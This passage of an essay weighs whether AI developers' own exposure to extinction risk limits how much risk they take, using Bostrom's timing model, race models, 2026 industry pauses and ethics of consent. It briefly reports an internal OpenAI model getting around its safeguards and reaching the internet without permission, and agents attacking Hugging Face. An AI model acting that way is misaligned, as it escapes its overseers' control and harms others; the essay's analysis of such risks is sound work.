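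Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase life expectancy at any extinction risk *p* below 97%, because 1,400 × (1 − *p*) would be greater than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

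Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually without some great medical advance. People could also wait for AI to become safer, as the patient could wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's basic timing formula weighs the safety gained by waiting against the chance of dying in the meantime. The table applies it to people of different ages, assuming that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

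| Years left without AI | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Risk at which to stop waiting | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 96% | 13% | 13 years |

The person with 40 years left should stop waiting at 19%. At that level another year of safety work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but she would also have about a 2% chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The person with ten years left faces a much higher chance of dying while he waits, so he would launch at a risk that a young adult would find far too high. Both want to live as long as possible, and neither is bolder than the other. (The formula gives everyone a constant yearly chance of death, which is unrealistic, since the chance rises with age.)

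Bostrom also considers people who value later years less than earlier ones. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double the years they have left. He models this preference with a mild curve on which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and this lowers the highest acceptable risk of death from 97% to about 93%. Someone with a much stronger preference, to whom 1,400 years seemed only twice as good as 40, would accept at most a 50% risk. If they seemed only a tenth better, she would accept at most 9%. The very high limits therefore depend on how much people would want the later centuries, which nobody has experienced.

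In most versions of his model, the best delay is a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He adds that a badly managed pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret programmes, and that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

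In *Full speed ahead!*, a sharp reply to the paper, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade others that future generations matter enormously. Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent and measures people's wellbeing instead of asking what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, but this is a guess, and he cites no survey. The YouGov poll of American adults doesn't test it either, because YouGov asked how likely they thought extinction was, not how much risk of it they would accept.

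Another critic, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expected people to use its narrow calculation about life expectancy as a general argument for speed. Bostrom apparently replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse focusing only on existing people, but that this focus could be part of a more complicated moral view and was worth studying separately. That is a fair defence of the research, and it also means that it would be wrong to quote the 97% as his opinion of how much risk the world should take.

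Life expectancy also doesn't distinguish a chance that everyone dies from the certain death of the same fraction of people, though many people care about the difference. Bostrom notes that the risk in his calculation could equally be the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The same calculation would approve a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people at random and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Jones's model likewise treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. He acknowledges that many people would feel differently about these two cases, and that accounting for this could lower his thresholds.

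### Do developers hope to live for centuries?

Smith suggests that some people build AI because they think it may make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. Rulers have long sought immortality, and rich people now invest heavily in speculative longevity companies. In an essay that Smith quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that AI might help to double the human lifespan to 150. Many people now alive could then live long enough for medicine to add years to their lives faster than the years pass, although he said there was no guarantee that biology allows this. Smith observes that someone who cared only about himself might prefer a 25% chance of dying within a decade to certain death a few decades later.

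Smith's explanation is a conjecture about motive. He cites no developer who admits to this motive, believes that most founders also care about other people, and thinks that the race with rivals matters more. The essay shows that Amodei hopes people will live longer, but not that he takes risks to extend his own life.

If the hope does influence developers, it gives them a reason to gamble that many outsiders share. A founder in his forties has about as many years left as the average person in Bostrom's calculation, while a retired teacher with cancer has far fewer. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But they may not feel this way. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year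 in exchange for excellent health. People so reluctant to give up time might not want to gamble with it, though they were asked about better health, not extra centuries of life. An old woman may also care more about her grandchildren's safety than about living longer.

Longer life would also make developers' gains more like everyone else's. In the earlier example, the typical person accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.8%, and the developer up to 33%. If success also gave each of them a second lifetime worth as much as the one they have, their gains as a fraction of what they would lose in extinction would rise from 0.05 and 0.5 to 1.05 and 1.5. Their thresholds would then rise to 51% and 60%. The developer would still accept more risk, but the proportional gap would be much smaller. This helps the shared-exposure argument, as long as the life-extending treatments exist and reach everyone.

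### Disliking the gamble itself

In standard economics, people are cautious because each further dollar or year is worth less to them than the one before. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a reasonable person can also give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, regardless of how much she values each outcome on its own. In Buchak's theory, such a person values a gamble with two outcomes by taking the value of the worse one and adding the improvement the better one would bring, multiplied by a weight that may be smaller than the better outcome's probability.

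Suppose that the weight is the square of the probability, so that a 90% chance of success counts as 81%. In the notation used earlier, this person goes ahead only if

(1 − *p*)² > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The developer's threshold then falls from 33% to 18%. At a 20% risk, two colleagues with the same salary, life expectancy and estimate of the danger could therefore disagree about whether to continue. The typical person's threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. Bostrom's 97% falls only to 83%, because even a strong dislike of risk has a limited effect when the prize is 35 times what a person already has.

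Growiec and Prettner suspect that the leaders of AI companies dislike risk less than most people do, since they have succeeded in business by taking chances. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Someone may risk his savings on a new company and still wear a seat belt, and we can't infer from either choice what risk of extinction he would accept.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would tolerate from continued AI development. Few people have stated theirs, but Aaronson put his at 2%, according to Häggström (2025) in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He reasoned that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save people from them. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström declines to give an exact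 figure for himself, but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well above 10%.

Elon Musk's remark about wanting to be alive to see the outcome, even a bad one, shows his attitude but not how much risk he would accept. Taken literally, it means that a bad outcome he witnesses has some appeal that a bad outcome after his death would lack. It may also have been just a way of coping with something he thinks he can't prevent, since he had said that AI was coming whether he took part or not.

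A few people do not agree that human extinction would be a great loss. If Anyone Builds It quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), who asked whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. The same page quotes an account of a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of favouring humans over digital life. Someone with this view might still fear his own death, but his *L* would be smaller than that of a person who also wants humanity to continue, so he would accept a higher risk for the same gain.

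### Two per cent at a time

A tolerable risk can become intolerable if people take it often enough. Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter separately to each new model. If Sam Altman could accept a 2% risk from one release, he could presumably accept it from the next, and so could the heads of rival companies. After a few dozen releases, Häggström writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

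If each release independently carries a 2% risk, the probability of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*.

| Releases | Chance that humanity survives them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

Real releases would not be independent. If all 35 used the same method of control, and the method either worked or didn't, the first release might show which, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But each new system is likely to be more capable than the last, so a method that controlled one could fail on the next. The total would then be between 2% and 51%, provided that the risk of each release was 2%.

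Aaronson's definition avoids the mistake because it covers the risk from continued AI development as a whole. A developer who uses the whole 2% for one release has none left for later ones. The developer could justify another 2% if the next model brought large new benefits, but not by counting the same hoped-for cures again.

### Whose appetite should count

A mountaineer can decide for herself how much danger a summit is worth. An AI developer's decision affects people with very different attitudes to danger, and he does not know most of those attitudes. He could follow his own attitude, try to estimate the average, or give most weight to cautious people.

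Buchak defends the cautious choice in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). She argues that someone who chooses for another person without knowing that person's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If he knows the person's attitude, he should use that instead. For example, a trustee who manages a stranger's savings should not put them all into one promising company just because he would do that with his own money. The stranger might be glad of the profit, but if the company failed, she could fairly complain that she would never have taken the chance. The caution has to be reasonable because a trustee who refused every risk on her behalf could not even let a taxi take her to hospital.

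On this principle, a developer's own taste for risk gives him no reason to take chances with other people's lives. His survival instinct is also a poor substitute for theirs, because he may fear death as much as they do and still weigh a gamble differently. If the cautious person in the earlier example is being reasonable, the developer should accept no more than a 2.4% risk on her behalf, even if he would accept 33% for himself.

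The main objection is that caution also leads to deaths. At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year and 310 million in five years, which is 3.9% of humanity. The more of these deaths someone expects a successful AI to eventually prevent, the more a delay has to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If AI would have prevented all of them, a five-year delay would have to cut that risk by roughly 3.9 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die because of it. If AI would have prevented only one in ten, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough.

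Buchak's principle does not remove this difficulty. A developer can use it to decide how cautiously to choose for a dying man and how cautiously for a child, but the man may need an early launch while the child would be safer with a later one. The developer still has to decide how much of the man's chance of survival to give up for the child's safety. The developer also cannot assume that waiting is the safe option for everyone, because the man will almost certainly die if he waits.

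Launching too soon is the larger mistake because if the system kills everyone, nobody can try again. Many people would die during an unnecessary delay, but the survivors could still launch the system later. Extinction would also mean that future generations would never exist, which is why Bostrom concluded in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if those generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

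## Why a wish to survive may not slow a developer in a race

The acceptance threshold applies to a developer choosing between building AI and leaving the world as it is. No single company has that choice, because its rivals can build the same technology. If they do, a developer who stops still faces most of the danger. A wish to survive therefore gives a developer reason to stop only to the extent that stopping would lower the risk of extinction, and the reduction might be very small even if the risk is enormous.

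### What one company's restraint achieves

Suppose several companies are racing, and together they create a 20% risk of extinction. If one stops while the others continue, the risk falls to 19%. If the head of that company counts the loss of his life as 1, stopping reduces his expected loss by 0.01. Leading the race is worth 0.05 to him if humanity survives, a tenth of the gain assumed for the developer in the earlier examples. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if he continues, so the lead is worth 0.04 in expectation. He continues because this is more than the 0.01 he would gain by stopping.

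If all the companies slowed down together and used the time to cut the risk to 5%, each developer would save 0.15. They would all prefer this to the race, even if they gave up everything they hoped to gain by leading.

| What happens | Risk of extinction | Expected loss of life | Expected gain from leading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone races and he leads | 20% | −0.20 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
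| He stops alone | 19% | −0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Everyone slows down | 5% | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The developer fears death and estimates the odds correctly, but would stop alone only if stopping cut the risk by more than four percentage points. An engineer who resigns, as Coxon did, probably lowers the risk by even less than a company that stops.

The example leaves out cures and other shared benefits because it assumes that a slowdown only delays them and that the founder lives to enjoy them. If slowing down lost them for good, and they were worth more than about 0.14 to him, he would prefer to race. He must also be confident of leading to stay in the race. With a one-in-five chance, his expected gain would shrink to 0.008 and he would do better to stop, so founders who overrate their chances are more likely to stay in. The example also assumes that his rivals neither copy his restraint nor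 speed up when he drops out.

A greater danger would not necessarily make him stop. If the risk were 60% with him in the race and 59% without him, stopping would still save only 0.01, while the lead would be worth 0.02. He would stop only if the risk were above 80%, because he would then be unlikely to live to enjoy the lead.

Katja Grace makes the same point about AI users in her article for AI Impacts. If many people are choosing whether to use dangerous systems, and each expects the others to use them enough to destroy humanity anyway, even someone who would refuse if the decision were theirs alone has a reason to go ahead. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this can happen even when everyone judges the danger correctly.

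### A race that every team can lose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

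A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives every team 0, so no team profits from it or escapes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how bad the team thinks a rival's victory would be. Teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.9. A team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Since a win is worth 0.9, this adds 0.009 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins slightly more dangerous, which subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the other team makes a cut too. They continue until both reach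 0.5, where the gain from a further cut would equal the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety.

Economists call this stopping point a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster at this equilibrium is 1 − µ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or zero if µ is at least *en*. The table uses the model's formulas with µ set at 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

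| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity makes every case safer, and extra teams make every case in the table more dangerous. (There is an exception when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own. Weak teams then take the chances, and in a larger field a weak team is less likely to win.)

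More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know their own or their rivals' capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a narrower lead makes the winner less safe. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now compare their models on public tests, which brings them closer to the case where capability is public, though they still don't know how far away superintelligence is.

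The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies overtake one another and can talk to each other. But in the model, teams still cut back on safety even though a disaster would harm them all equally.

### Why the careful want to arrive first

In the race example, a developer who stopped made everyone slightly safer. But a developer who thinks he is more careful than his rivals may believe that stopping would make everyone less safe. Suppose he puts the risk at 20% if he leads and 23% if a careless competitor does. Stopping would add 0.03 to his own expected loss, so his wish to survive becomes a reason to race. Coxon attributed this kind of belief to staff at Anthropic. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an earlier essay by Dario Amodei, Mowshowitz similarly reads Amodei as committed to racing because others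 will go ahead regardless.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's "Race to the Top" as an attempt to set an example that competitors have a reason to copy, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, for instance, Amodei asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that an example has more influence when it comes from the leader, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

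He also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the model, this view is a high *e* towards those states. A developer who expects a rival to use a working AI to dominate other people has a high *e* even without hating that rival.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company which races to set a good example also induces others to race. He adds that a company can, by Amodei's own account, set the example from second place. The 2013 model gives some idea of how much risk a new competitor can add. With full enmity, a µ of 1 and no information, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The model treats all teams as alike, so it can't be used to estimate how much good an unusually careful one would do. But such a team would have to improve its rivals' conduct enough to make up for the extra competition.

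Every company can believe that it is the most careful, but most of them must be wrong. Racing on that belief can be reasonable, because leaving the race to a company that took no precautions could be disastrous. But a developer who is wrong about being the most careful will increase the risk to his own life by racing to protect it.

### Agreement between people who would die together

No developer would profit from its competitors' ruin in an extinction. In many other contests, one side does profit from the other's ruin, as when a shop drives its competitor out of business and gets the customers, so the two sides may have little to offer each other. In the race example, every developer would prefer the joint slowdown, at −0.05, to the race, at −0.16. A developer who wants to live therefore has a selfish reason to seek an agreement, to support a law that binds him and his competitors, and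 to let inspectors in. The chemical plant's owners have much less reason to do these things, since they would lose money under any rule that stopped the discharge.

Fear of death can also help keep an agreement in force. Suppose the companies have slowed down, the risk is 5%, and one developer considers secretly resuming to take a lead worth 0.05, on a scale where survival is worth 1. If this would raise the risk to 6%, he loses 0.01 from the added risk and gains about 0.047 from the lead, so he cheats. If it would raise the risk to 12%, he loses 0.07 and gains 0.044, so he keeps his word even if nobody is watching. He cheats only if the resulting risk would be below about 9.5%.

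When one developer's cheating would add little to the danger, the others have to be able to detect it. If they found out and started racing again, the cheater would be back at −0.16, so a developer who expected this would not cheat. Such checks can also create risk, because they reveal how close rivals are, and in the 2013 model that knowledge often makes a race more dangerous. If the agreement then collapsed, the developers could be worse off than if they had known less. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

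An agreement to slow down may not need to include every developer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, for example by training their models on the output of American models. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This weakens the assumption that rivals would carry on regardless, but the estimate concerns a slowdown by the whole American industry, so it is poor evidence that one American company could slow the others by stopping.

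### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the race example, because a company with a long lead can pause and still be ahead afterwards, while one that pauses in a close race gives up its position and leaves most of the danger in place.

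By July, many people in the industry were asking for help with a joint slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that AI might soon need to slow down but that no company could risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone cooperated.

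On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison described it. Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki both signed. The signatories said that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for preparations and did not call for a slowdown at that point. People who feared extinction would have good reason to sign, but signing required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of how much they would give up.

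Amodei went further in September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He expected a coordinated slowdown to give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Anthropic took only one of his three steps alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two were coordination among companies in democracies and an international effort that would include authoritarian governments. Evaluators do not slow development themselves, but they could detect a company that broke an agreement.

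Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. The governments were less willing. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Altman later said that companies should begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law, and that no competitive pressure justified recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But in the autumn OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing more advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

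Both companies did hold back some work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for a time in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable successors.

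OpenAI published a proposal on the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants the industry to limit how far AI can surpass human abilities and to raise the limit only as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, so that cautious developers would not fall behind their rivals.

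These pauses show that companies sometimes stop alone, which a crude version of the race argument would rule out. The race example allows for short pauses. A pause that gave up a tenth of the expected value of leading would lose the developer 0.004, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by half a percentage point. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's six-week delay and will make up some of the lost time, so the delay may have set the company back by less than six weeks.

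### Fear of death and other reasons to slow down

A company leader who feared extinction might have done all these things, but so might one who worried only about regulators and the share price. The US government had already interrupted AI companies' business. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models after officials examined its capabilities. Any company with that experience has a reason to look careful before the government intervenes again.

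The law can also discourage a slowdown. Competitors who agreed to slow down together might be breaking the rules against cartels. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Two companies may therefore keep racing even though their leaders fear extinction, because their lawyers advise against a deal.

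Commercial motives are just as hard to rule out. Amodei's September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and some readers took it for marketing. He announced the November delay eleven days after the listing, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. They might have risen anyway, since a broker recommended them and they joined a major share index on the same day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks that slowing down benefits AI companies financially because each advance costs far more than the last. But both companies have acknowledged that restraint makes them lose ground to their rivals.

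Even the purpose of Anthropic's delay is consistent with several motives. The company delayed partly to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A thief who copied them could misuse a dangerous model, and would also have taken some of the company's most valuable property.

A much longer stop would be harder to explain as good business, especially if the law allowed the company to continue and customers were waiting for the next model. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. But if its rivals kept going, a selfish wish to survive would not explain such a stop either, because in the race example the developer would give up 0.04 to save 0.01 by stopping. To stop, the developer would have to care about other people's lives as well as his own, or expect his rivals to follow him.

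## Sharing a danger does not give permission to impose it

Suppose a developer stood to gain as much from success and lose as much in extinction as everyone else, and shared their estimate of the odds and their tolerance for risk. Acting in his own interest, he would make the choice that each of them would have made. People could still object that he had risked their lives without asking them.

### The taxi at the bridge

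Häggström illustrates the objection with a taxi ride. A woman is travelling with her two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and she politely declines.

Häggström describes a driver who asks his passengers' permission before taking a risk, even though he would die with them if it went wrong. He contrasts the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people Häggström thought the release might endanger.

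The case is a poor test of consent because the jump's risk so far outweighs its benefit. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death shortens life by almost five months on average, while the jump saves five minutes. Any sensible passenger would object to that, whether or not the driver had asked. Suppose instead that leaking gas has poisoned all four people in the car, and that arriving at the hospital five minutes later would give each of them a 3% chance of dying. The jump now improves everyone's chances of survival, and the driver faces the same risks and benefits as his passengers.

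If he has time to ask and jumps without a word, they can complain that he treated a decision about their lives as his alone, even though he didn't worsen their prospects or take advantage of them. Most people would probably forgive him, but the complaint is about more than manners, because one of them might have known of a hospital on this side of the canal.

Perhaps the passengers would have agreed. This matters a great deal if the gas has knocked them out, because the driver can then do no better than guess carefully what they would want. If they are awake, he could have turned round and asked them instead of guessing.

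The driver might also stop the car, unlock the doors and announce that he is going to jump. Anyone who stays has more or less accepted the risk, as the Titan's passengers did by boarding. If the doors are locked, staying is no sign of agreement, and nobody can get out of a world in which someone is building superintelligence.

A taxi driver who shares his passengers' danger is better than one who steers by remote control from an office and would be unharmed in a crash. But sharing the danger doesn't show him what they want or let them out of the car.

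Häggström sees three differences between the taxi and AI: nobody knows the odds for AI, the stakes are far larger, and the driver asks the passenger first. He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The points about odds and asking seem right, but the point about stakes is doubtful, because AI's possible benefits are also far larger than saving five minutes, and how much risk is acceptable depends on the ratio of gain to loss.

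### Exposure, reciprocity and consent

A developer's exposure to extinction establishes only that he is in danger too. It does not establish that we all endanger one another or that we have all accepted the danger, though these claims are easily confused.

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) argued that an injured person is entitled to compensation if the activity that hurt her created a danger greater than, and different in kind from, the danger she created for the other side. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, so each has to put up with the ordinary hazards of driving. Fletcher calls such risks reciprocal. The risks between two aeroplanes in the same airspace are also reciprocal, but the risk an aeroplane imposes on people in a house below is not, because they pose no danger to the pilot. Under the legal principles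 Fletcher cites, pilots and owners had to pay for damage on the ground even if nobody had been careless, but for a mid-air collision only if somebody had been careless.

The pilot would probably die in the crash that destroyed the house, but this makes no difference to Fletcher's test, which depends on whether the householder endangers the pilot in return. A risk can therefore be one-sided even when both people are fully exposed to it. Rival AI developers endanger each other with their systems, as two pilots do. Nearly everyone else is in the householder's position, endangered by the developers without endangering them in return.

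A defender could reply that ordinary people also put developers at risk, for example by driving, and help pay for AI through their subscriptions. But Fletcher expects people to tolerate only everyday dangers from one another, such as keeping a dog, and not greater ones, such as bringing an unruly horse into a city. Hardly anyone outside the AI industry does anything with a 10% chance of killing everyone in it.

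Fletcher was writing about who should pay after an accident, not who may take the risk. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a ship's captain kept his vessel tied to a dock through a two-day storm, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that leaving would have been foolhardy but still made the shipping company pay. Someone may thus impose a one-sided risk for good reasons, as long as the victim can be compensated afterwards, which would be impossible after extinction.

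In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) rejects Fletcher's principle. He finds no compelling moral reason for it and thinks two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. In the imagined case, everyone gains equally, so the benefits no longer count against the developer. But the developer could still avoid imposing the risk by not building the system, whereas the public can do very little to avoid it.

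People can also impose similar risks on each other without consent, as when two neighbours burn leaves beside each other's fences. Consent can exist without shared danger too. A patient may agree to an operation that could kill her but poses no danger to the surgeon. A drunk driver is in as much danger as a passenger who doesn't know he has been drinking, but he still wrongs her.

The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that expected value calculations treat exposing oneself to a serious danger for some advantage as morally no different from exposing someone else. The acceptance threshold has the same limitation, since neither *G* nor *L* depends on who made the choice.

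### A fair system of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though good enough reasons can override it. He then tries out a series of rules for when reasons are good enough.

It is too permissive to allow any risk that is outweighed by a greater benefit to somebody, because a Swedish factory could then endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of the country profited enough. Requiring a benefit to the endangered person herself is too strict. Someone in Stockholm could then forbid most strangers' car journeys, since she gains nothing from them.

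Hansson then allows risks that people run in common for their common advantage. This permits driving, but it doesn't let people exchange different risks. A woman may breathe pollution from a factory whose products she never buys, while someone who uses those products breathes pollution from a distant factory that makes goods she does buy. Both can benefit overall. To allow such exchanges, Hansson considers whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage. But this test would permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society. His final version therefore adds fairness by requiring that a risk belong to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

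AI development would have trouble meeting this condition today. At a 10% risk, the typical person in the earlier example expects to lose from the project, while the developer expects to gain. In the imagined case where everyone has the same stakes and attitudes, AI development could meet the condition, because a project worth the risk to the developer would also be worth it to the typical person, and she would receive an equal share of the benefits.

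Hansson's condition, as worded, does not require anyone to ask her. He does describe each endangered person as a sovereign individual, and he says the rule still needs to be spelled out, so a fair system might have to give each person a say in how it runs. But someone who takes the condition as it stands could conclude that the developer in the imagined case has not wronged her.

Even then, her own advantage and her fair share would justify the risk, rather than the developer's exposure to it. The project would meet the condition equally well if he lived safely on another planet, provided it improved her prospects just as much and on equally fair terms. Hansson also remarks that it makes a moral difference whether someone seeking a fortune risks his own life or somebody else's. A developer risks both, and his willingness to risk his own life doesn't excuse risking other people's.

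Technological progress has made most people much better off, but Hansson's discussion of averages gives a reason to doubt that AI can be accepted as one more part of it. Good and bad luck even out over many thousands of car journeys, so a policy that is right on average will save lives in practice. Good luck elsewhere can't offset a nuclear war, however many other decisions the policy covers. Extinction would similarly end the whole exchange of risks and benefits, with no later gains to make up for it.

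### Each person's own prospects

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is right only if it can be justified to every individual. On their view, many small benefits can't add up to outweigh one person's death, so no number of prevented headaches could justify letting someone die. This principle is clear enough when the outcome is certain, but most real actions only make harm more or less likely.

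*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes the philosopher Johann Frick's answer, which is to judge a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die. If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. Frick would use the second, because he could tell every child, including those who die, that it was the best choice for that child.

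On this view, a developer could justify a project to someone by showing that it improves that person's prospects. The developer's own exposure to the danger is at most evidence of this. It can be good evidence, just as a cook who eats his own soup gives his guests a reason to think it is safe. But a guest with a nut allergy learns very little about whether the soup is safe for her from watching him eat it. Likewise, the developer's willingness to take the gamble is informative only to the extent that he resembles the people he is taking it for and is right about the odds.

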